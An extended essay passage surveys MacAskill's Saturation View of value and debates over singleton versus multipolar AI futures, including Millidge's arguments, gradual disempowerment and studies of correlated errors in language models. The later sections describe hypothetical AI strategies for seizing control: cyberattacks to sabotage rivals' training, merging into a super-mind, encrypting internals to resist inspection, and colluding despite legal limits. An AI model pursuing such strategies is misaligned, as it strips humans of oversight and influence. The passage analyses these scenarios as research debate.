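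Value within one life seems less separable. Chappell argues in *Value Holism* that the value of a good such as having a child may depend on whether the person has already had a similar one. MacAskill speculates that very similar people might count, to some degree, as parts of the same life even if they lived in different galaxies. But someone who learned that a distant stranger had the same memories and character would not normally conclude that their own happiness mattered less.

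### An infinite universe

An infinite universe causes problems for the total view as well. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, adding one more or ending world hunger leaves total welfare infinite. If it also contains infinitely many miserable people, there may be no meaningful total.

The Saturation View gives every such world a finite value. It can also rank some worlds that the total view cannot. Suppose one world contains infinitely many copies of a single happy life, and another contains the same copies and a few very different happy lives. Both have infinite welfare, but the Saturation View ranks the second higher because it contains a wider variety of happy lives.

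MacAskill also compares his theory with Ord's version of the total view, which uses hyperreal numbers, a system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. If the welfare of successive generations is +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on, the running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2 and swings ever more widely. In Ord's system the total is infinitely large, but whether it is positive or negative depends on an arbitrary mathematical choice, so the system cannot establish that a world containing only happy lives is better than this one. On the Saturation View, the happy world is better if its good experiences cover the same part of the map as the other world's, because it has no suffering to subtract.

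But a sufficiently large and varied universe might already contain every possible experience infinitely many times. Every region would then be full, so in the nine-cell model the good experiences would be worth 9 and the bad ones −9, no matter what anyone did. One critic said that murder would not change how good such a world was. MacAskill concedes that we may live in a universe like this.

He leans towards using hyperreals himself, but only for intensity. One more happy life in a full region would then add an infinitely small amount of brightness, enough to break a tie between worlds with the same ordinary value. This answers the complaint that nothing would matter. But in a universe where every region is full, every choice is a tie of this kind, and how some ties are broken again depends on the arbitrary mathematical choice. The total view does no better in such a universe, so the objection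 mainly undermines MacAskill's claim that his view has an advantage there.

### Whether the accountant may vote

Thornley's objection that variety benefits nobody raises the question of how we may add up welfare. *The Reified Referent* compares the total view to an accountant who counts the votes of people who feel something. On the Saturation View, the accountant also votes, by discounting a joy for its similarity to other joys, even though nobody feels that similarity. The paper likens this to five friends choosing a restaurant. Three choose hummus and two choose Indian food, but someone sends them all to the Indian restaurant because too many people elsewhere are eating hummus.

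Commenters replied that adding the votes is also a choice, since one could instead average them or give more weight to the worst off. In the discussion of *The Reified Referent* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader added that the badness of death also seems to depend on a comparison nobody experiences, between a person's absence and the life they could have had.

These replies show that the total view needs an outside judgement too. But the Saturation View still differs in letting how much a person's joy counts depend on strangers, rather than only on that person. The accountant analogy is therefore a vivid objection to the loss of separability, and it will not persuade anyone who has already accepted that loss.

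### Suffering that counts for almost nothing

MacAskill considers what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem the strongest argument against his theory. If the badness of suffering also levels off, adding more hardly matters once there is enough of the same kind. Suppose one corner type in the nine-cell model already contains 4 million units of suffering. Another 4 million would lower the value of the world by only 0.000002. A single pleasure with a welfare of 0.001, in a centre cell that no other good experience has lit, would outweigh this added suffering.

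This may also apply to the real world. A LessWrong reader of Forethought's follow-up suggested that, on this view, the suffering of animals on factory farms would count for less than people often assume. Billions of chickens live in much the same conditions, and each suffers as much as it would if it were the only one.

One alternative is to let suffering add up without limit and apply saturation only to good experiences. But that would bring fanaticism back. A tiny chance of enough extra suffering could outweigh an almost certain utopia, and a huge number of barely bad experiences could be worse than any amount of agony. MacAskill could also limit how bad suffering can be but set that limit much higher than the limit on good. Extra suffering would then count for little only when there was already an astronomical amount of it, and no amount of happiness could make up for suffering that was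 vast and varied enough. He is unsure whether this last implication is a fault.

He argues that any theory with a limit on badness has a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Imagine a coin toss decides whether the universe is empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing, or accept an arrangement that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is full. Near the limit, the trillion lives count for almost nothing, so accepting has the higher expected value. We must therefore accept fanaticism, accept that added suffering can count for almost nothing, or find some other way of choosing between gambles. This is a good defence against rival theories with the same limit, but it does not make the verdict about the trillion lives more believable.

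If the negative side works like the positive side, Diverse Hell, with its many different tortures, is worse than Uniform Hell, even though Uniform Hell contains slightly more suffering. In his reply to readers of Forethought's draft, MacAskill says that people who reject this conclusion can treat all suffering as one type. Variety among tortures then makes nothing worse. But suffering would then more often count for little, since every other pain, whatever its kind, would reduce how much each pain counts.

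### Buterin's worry about inequality

Buterin suggested that the theory would favour the rich. If a billion people had equal, moderately good lives, the theory might imply that one extra unit of resources should go entirely to one person. That person would become the first tycoon, whereas moderately good lives would already be common.

MacAskill answers that a type does not include how well off someone is. Extra money adds variety only if it changes the kind of life someone has. If types stay fixed, inequality never makes the world better, and the rule f can make it worse. With f(u) = u, two similar experiences with a welfare of 10 each contribute as much intensity as a pair with 19 and 1. If f is the square root, which gives more weight to improving experiences with low welfare, the equal pair contributes 6.3 and the unequal pair 5.4.

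This also answers a worry in *The Reified Referent* that variety would favour wild swings between joy and misery. It only partly answers Buterin, because wealth usually changes what a person's life is like. A tycoon with a private island and a staff of fifty has experiences nobody else in Buterin's example has. MacAskill accepts that such an unequal world could be better, and compares it to an unequal world that contains great art. His preference for experiences over whole lives should reduce the problem, since most of the tycoon's meals, friendships and headaches resemble everyone else's.

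### Whether anyone could draw the map

The theory depends on a map that nobody has, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that nobody could draw one. The essay agrees with Mill that people discover which lives are worth living by trying them. This knowledge is scattered among families, trades and communities, much of it is impossible to write down, and some of it does not exist yet. The essay quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's point that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". It concludes that variety is valuable because it lets people discover and create what is worth caring about, and that treating variety as an end in itself is a mistake.

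MacAskill partly supports the critics by describing the map as a structure designed to produce the rankings people want. The map's level of detail is one such design choice. One reader imagined a person who experiences friendship, scholarship, sport and art, and asked whether copying this life would be so bad just because it left out an ascetic who spent decades on one kind of painting. The rich life might cover almost everything important on a coarse map, but with a very fine map the theory would reward people for collecting trivial variations. *Unflattening Saturationism by Computing Experience* makes the problem harder by treating an experience as the product of memory and expectation as well as sensory input, so the sight of a snake would be a different experience for someone who had only ever seen trees.

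The essay is right that the theory would make a poor blueprint, because a planner who assigned people to different regions of the map would be guessing about lives nobody had tried. But a theory can be correct about what makes one future better than another even if nobody can calculate which one is better. Doctors knew that health was good long before they could measure most of it. Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it needs a standard for comparing them. And if the Saturation View is true but the map is mostly unknown, people have a strong reason to allow the experiments in living that the essay defends.

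One reader asked in the comments whether the essay opposed all theorising of this kind. A reply on the Cosmos Institute site cited Thomas Malthus, whose predictions about population failed because he could not foresee what people would discover or come to value. His example is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts, but a weaker objection to MacAskill's main claim, which is about which outcomes would be better, not which will happen.

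### A narrow target and a public good

MacAskill draws two consequences for the long-term future. The first is that the best futures are a very small target. Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* that a mind with nearly all human values, but without boredom, might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. Katja Grace answered that it does not seem hard to specify something much better than that. On the Saturation View, something much better could still fall far short of the best. If human-like experiences account for only 5 per cent of the map's total value, a future with no other kind of experience could achieve at most 5 per cent of the possible value, even if it was joyful and full of variety. The rest would require AI or alien forms of life that people might find hard to recognise as good.

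Nobody knows the true percentage. A narrow target is a reason to avoid decisions that would permanently exclude unfamiliar minds, but ordinary good futures are still worth hoping for, because even 5 per cent of an enormous amount could be far better than the world today.

The second consequence is that variety may be a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone who cares about it but individuals have too little reason to provide it. In the nine-cell model, suppose eight groups could each have 75 units of welfare by living the best kind of life, which is one of the side types. If they all do so, the world is worth 5.94. If seven of them switch to the seven other outer types, each losing 3.75 units, total welfare falls by about 4 per cent but the world's value rises to 8.84.

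Suppose also that each group values every switch, including its own, as much as 1 unit of its own welfare. No group would then switch alone, because it would lose 3.75 units of welfare for something it values at 1. If seven groups switch together, each loses 3.75 units for something it values at 7. But any of them would do better still by keeping the best life while the other six switched, so the groups would need a binding agreement or an authority that could enforce the switch.

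## Whether competing minds would stay distinct and keep values we recognise

Those who argue for a singleton assume that competition gradually removes whatever does not help an agent to grow, while those who argue for many agents assume that the agents will stay separate and differ enough to check one another. Evidence could support or undermine either assumption.

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses "monotheism" to mean a future in which one AI controls everything, and "polytheism" to mean a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power. A polytheistic world can survive mistakes in its first AIs. Millidge thinks that safety researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 safe without seeing it or its precursors. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well after a few years of trial and error on earlier systems.

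But even well-made AIs could lose their values later, either through the selection that worries defenders of a singleton or because they keep changing their opinions as they learn from one another. Most possible values have little to do with human welfare, so even random drift would probably lead the AIs away from it.

### What competition selects for

In a December 2025 talk, posted on LessWrong as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge doubts that competition must end in a world of identical growth-seekers. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has taken over the ocean. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, so specialists do well. When a species becomes common, its rivals and predators also gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

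Suppose one kind of AI grows by 3 per cent a year while it is rare, but loses 0.4 percentage points of growth for every tenth of the population it makes up, because others learn to exploit its habits. A second kind always grows by 1 per cent. The first kind spreads until it makes up half the population, when both grow by 1 per cent. The busy lineage in the argument for a singleton took over because its advantage stayed the same however common it became. An AI might keep such an advantage if greater intelligence helped it in every situation, as intelligence helped humans displace many faster and stronger animals.

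Variety among plankton is weak evidence about values, because plankton presumably have none. Millidge's evidence about values comes from humans and other animals. Groups whose members helped one another beat loners, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Curiosity and play led animals to explore, while anger and envy deterred others from cheating or becoming too powerful. Competition produced all these drives, so it cannot always destroy them.

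Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and AIs might not meet all of them:

| Condition | Why it favours values we recognise | What might change among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Nobody can ignore everyone else's anger | One AI may get far ahead |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides do better by trading than by fighting | Two AIs may each want everything for a single purpose |
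| A need to prevent cheating | Honesty and a sense of justice are useful | AIs that can read one another's thoughts may not need them |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may remember every betrayal |
| Communication | Agents can reach agreements | AIs may exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "do not steal" | AIs may calculate each time whether stealing would pay |

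The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why future dealings and equal power matter for cooperation. In each round, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5, and its victim gets nothing. If victims never cooperate again, a cheater gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the agents expect at least one more round on average. But if a cheater could seize its victim's resources and keep collecting 5 points every round, cheating would always bring more points than cooperating.

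On this account, selection would favour affection among AIs that depend on the same partners for a long time, and curiosity among AIs that cannot calculate in advance what is worth exploring. Better memories would strengthen these tendencies, but large gaps in power would weaken them.

### Cooperation that lasts only while it pays

In the LessWrong discussion of the talk, one commenter objected that cooperating out of self-interest is different from friendship, which means caring about someone for their own sake. As a child, the commenter had learned to ask their parents for lifts, but stopped almost immediately when this was no longer useful. AIs might drop their cooperative habits just as easily once they could gain from betrayal. They might also have little use for friends, since an AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself and use them to get more resources, which the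 commenter called "zombie dynamics".

Another commenter compared AIs to companies, which have reputations and can make agreements, but added that a world containing only companies would be dead. A third noted that humans evolved to cooperate with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and accepted that cooperation among AIs might exclude humans.

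The objection is right about what is worth preserving, but it does not show that AIs would lack it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and still produced people who care about their friends for the friends' sake. AIs that learn from human writing might acquire similar concerns, and selection might protect those concerns if AIs could inspect one another. Suppose a partnership is worth 10 to each partner, but each may later have a chance to gain 15 by betraying the other. If other AIs could see that an AI would take the 15, it might never find a partner, and so would do worse than an AI they could see was trustworthy. This would not guarantee friendship, though, because an AI could bind itself to keep a promise without feeling any affection.

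Researchers could test how long loyalty lasts by letting AI agents compete for computing power over many generations, copying the successful ones, and sometimes making betrayal profitable and hard to detect. If agents that began loyal stayed loyal and kept winning, that would support a world of many powers. If loyalty soon disappeared even under the conditions in the table, that would strengthen the case for one power that could limit competition.

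### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control even if no AI betrayed anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people, as governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, this dependence weakens, and people may have less influence through elections and consumer choice.

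This could happen without anyone planning it. A company may replace its staff to keep up with its competitors, and a government may automate its offices because the software makes fewer mistakes. The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that employ hardly anyone might use their wealth to influence laws, while AI-written news and entertainment could make the results seem normal.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 60 per cent of the income in an economy of size 100. If the economy grows to 10,000 and their share falls to 1 per cent, their income rises from 60 to 100, but they lose most of their economic influence. If their share falls to 0.1 per cent, their income falls to 10, and by then they may have no means of demanding more.

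In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. He thinks they leave out resistance, since people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technologies. Borrowing an image from a historian of warfare, he says an invention may open a door without forcing anyone to walk through it. He also expects that fear of a technological singularity could cause a "social singularity", an abrupt break in society, before the technology arrives. Even false expectations can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

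The campaigns and pauses of 2026 support Jedlička to some extent. But resistance depends on the leverage that people stand to lose. A strike can't stop a factory that runs without workers, for example. Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but only if people begin resisting early enough.

Gradual disempowerment supports some form of coordination among competing powers, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind. It is a weaker argument for a singleton, which might not need people either and would leave them nobody else to turn to. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what to expect. Many have never become democracies, but Norway was one before it found oil and has remained one. The case for a single power to restrain competition would be weaker if strong democracies still answered to voters when AI supplied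 most of their revenue, and stronger if voters lost influence in one competing democracy after another.

### From many agents to one supermind

A world of many powers could end if one AI pulled far ahead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares the leader's head start with the time an AI needs to double its capability. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 67 million times as capable. Millidge leans towards the slower case because training a new model commonly takes three to six months, and progress needs chips and electricity, which take months or years to supply.

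An AI with a short head start would have to act quickly. Millidge thinks its most promising method would be a cyberattack to sabotage its rivals' training, since gaining political influence would take too long. If that failed, the AI might still grow faster than its rivals, but they could unite against it. For example, an AI with a strength of 3 would defeat any single rival with a strength of 2 but lose to two of them together. Players of strategy games often form such alliances, so Millidge expects several powerful AIs to balance one another in the same way.

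People who work on safety face an awkward choice, because precautions that stop a dangerous AI from disabling its rivals also stop a well-meaning AI from disabling dangerous ones. Someone who expects a singleton to be bad might welcome a close race, because a short lead leaves little time to turn it into permanent control. But a close race also leaves developers less time to make their systems safe.

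Alliances cannot prevent a singleton that forms by consent. Millidge argues in his talk that empires stopped growing mainly because rulers had to rely on other people. A general sent to conquer new land might take the pharaoh's throne, and officials could keep the taxes they collected. An AI could send a copy of itself rather than a general, and stay in constant contact with it. AIs might also exchange internal states directly, which would carry far more information than speech. If these obstacles almost disappeared, separate AIs might combine into what Millidge calls a "super-mind", much as single cells once combined into animals. Joining might become more attractive as the super-mind grew, until no independent power remained.

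Two AIs with different goals could both gain by merging. Suppose one has 99 per cent of the power and wants paperclips, while the other has 1 per cent and wants staples. If they fight, each has a chance of winning equal to its share of power, and the war destroys a tenth of their resources. The larger AI can then expect 89.1 per cent of the original resources, and the smaller one 0.9 per cent. Both would do better with a merger that guaranteed them 99 and 1 per cent.

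The terms matter a great deal, however. One commenter described the merged mind as caring 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. If it maximised

0.99 × (number of paperclips) + 0.01 × (number of staples)

and both cost the same to make, it would produce no staples at all. The smaller AI should therefore demand a share of the resources, not just a weight in the new mind's goals. People who hope that a super-mind would preserve many different values should demand the same.

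Millidge is fairly hopeful about a super-mind's values because it would have to offer potential members something they wanted. He compares this to liberalism, which attracted people by letting them live in different ways under shared rules. But this need to attract members protects only agents whose consent the super-mind needs. People might not be among them, since they think and communicate slowly. Millidge suggests that better links between brains and computers could help them take part.

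A super-mind could also contain very different parts. Nerve cells and liver cells in a human body differ greatly but no longer live independently. Parts of a super-mind might likewise be highly specialised without having aims of their own. Millidge uses the term "mind cancer" for parts that begin to reproduce for their own benefit, although they could also be seen as minds regaining their independence. He also suggests a looser arrangement modelled on slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then separate again.

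### What could keep minds apart

Distance would limit any super-mind. A message can circle the Earth in about 0.13 seconds, but it takes about five hours to reach Pluto and over four years to reach the nearest star system. The distant parts of a mind spread that widely would have to act on their own and might drift apart. This favours many powers in deep space, but it gives hardly any protection against a single dominant mind on Earth, where human empires held together even when letters took months to arrive.

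An AI with other AIs nearby could protect itself by keeping its internal workings encrypted. This would make it harder to copy, predict or rewrite, and so give it a stronger bargaining position. But other AIs might refuse to trade with an AI they could not inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs, one of the tools on Buterin's list, might solve part of this problem by letting an AI prove that it would keep a particular promise without revealing anything else.

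An agent can also refuse to merge if it can defend itself with few resources. Millidge thinks that computer security generally favours defenders, especially if they have AI engineers, but he suspects that a superintelligence would be extremely good at breaking in. He expects a well-established space colony to be very hard to conquer. An AI that stopped its rivals from launching colonies could therefore gain most of the reachable universe, even if the rivals survived on Earth. It might have to hold them back for thousands or even millions of years.

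Law could limit mergers between AIs, as competition law does for companies. If no AI could control more than 30 per cent of the world's computing power, at least four would have to remain. The law could also ban rewriting another mind without its consent. Such rules would work only while the other powers together were strong enough to enforce them against any one that broke them, so governments would have to adopt them early. The remaining AIs might also collude and follow a single policy despite the limit.

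Even without these barriers, merging might stop well short of a single mind. Animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years, but single-celled bacteria still thrive. Developers could learn more about how far merging would go by comparing teams of AIs that share internal states with teams that only exchange messages. If sharing brought large gains that kept growing with team size, a world of many powers would probably be temporary, and people should concentrate on the terms of the eventual union. If the gains soon levelled off, or small agents could defend their independence with few resources, a lasting world of many powers would be a more realistic aim.

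### Whether today's AI models differ in kind

Separate minds could still be nearly identical. The best-known evidence that today's models are alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models and described 25 in detail. They collected about 26,000 real questions with no single right answer, such as requests for a metaphor about time. For 100 of these questions, each model wrote 50 answers with settings that encouraged variety.

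Software then turned each answer into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Two lists that match as closely as possible score 1. Pairs of answers to randomly chosen questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in advertisements for phone cases.

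A September 2026 reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues), showed that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that answered the same question with different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

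Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The original study had described two main groups of answers, one in which time was a river and one in which it was a weaver. In the new answers, 80.5 per cent included a river, 18.4 per cent a sculptor, 16.4 per cent a pickpocket and only 13.6 per cent a weaver. There were many rarer images, such as a train, a glacier and a candle. Time was one of the topics with the least varied answers, out of the 12 they tried.

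The new results correct the description of two groups, but the models' preference for rivers is still striking. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common images. "Time is a river" was a cliché long before computers existed, and neither study collected human answers, so we can't tell whether people would give more varied answers.

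Attempts to restore variety have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method of choosing words designed to increase variety. It reduced extreme repetition, but 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Many of the rarer images also appeared only when a model listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The models can therefore produce more variety than they usually do, but most users will see only the usual answers unless they ask for others.

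Shared mistakes are better evidence about whether AIs could check one another. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each problem had nine wrong answers. If the models had chosen among these at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied roughly evenly from 23 to 100 per cent across the 160 problems.

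*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in three collections of results, covering 349, 71 and 20 models. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate overall. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked them. If this pattern continues, AIs may become less useful as checks on one another as they improve.

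A benchmark on Colombian law shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. If each of the 15 had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. At least one of the real models gave the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, so they did know different things, but a simple vote could not identify which of them to trust.

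Two models can make the same errors without thinking alike. People also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, and if the official answer to a question is mistaken, the best models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Where models really are similar, the cause may be shared training material, such as the same websites or text written by other models, so developers might reduce the similarity by using different data.

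None of these studies measures goals or experiences. Two AIs could write the same metaphor while one served a hospital and the other tried to defraud it, and AIs that write very differently could have the same goal. The studies also cover only models that one industry built over a few years, most of which learned from human text and then from human ratings. Future minds that learn mainly from their own experience might diverge much more, but competition could make them more alike if everyone copied the most successful design.

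The most useful new evidence would be a comparison with human answers and a test of whether models with different data and designs make independent mistakes. If such models could catch one another's errors without becoming much less capable, the case for many powers would be stronger. If they still made the same mistakes, many powers would offer little protection against a shared fault, which would remove one of the main objections to a single power. But a single power would probably have the same fault, so the finding would favour it only if it could also detect its own mistakes.
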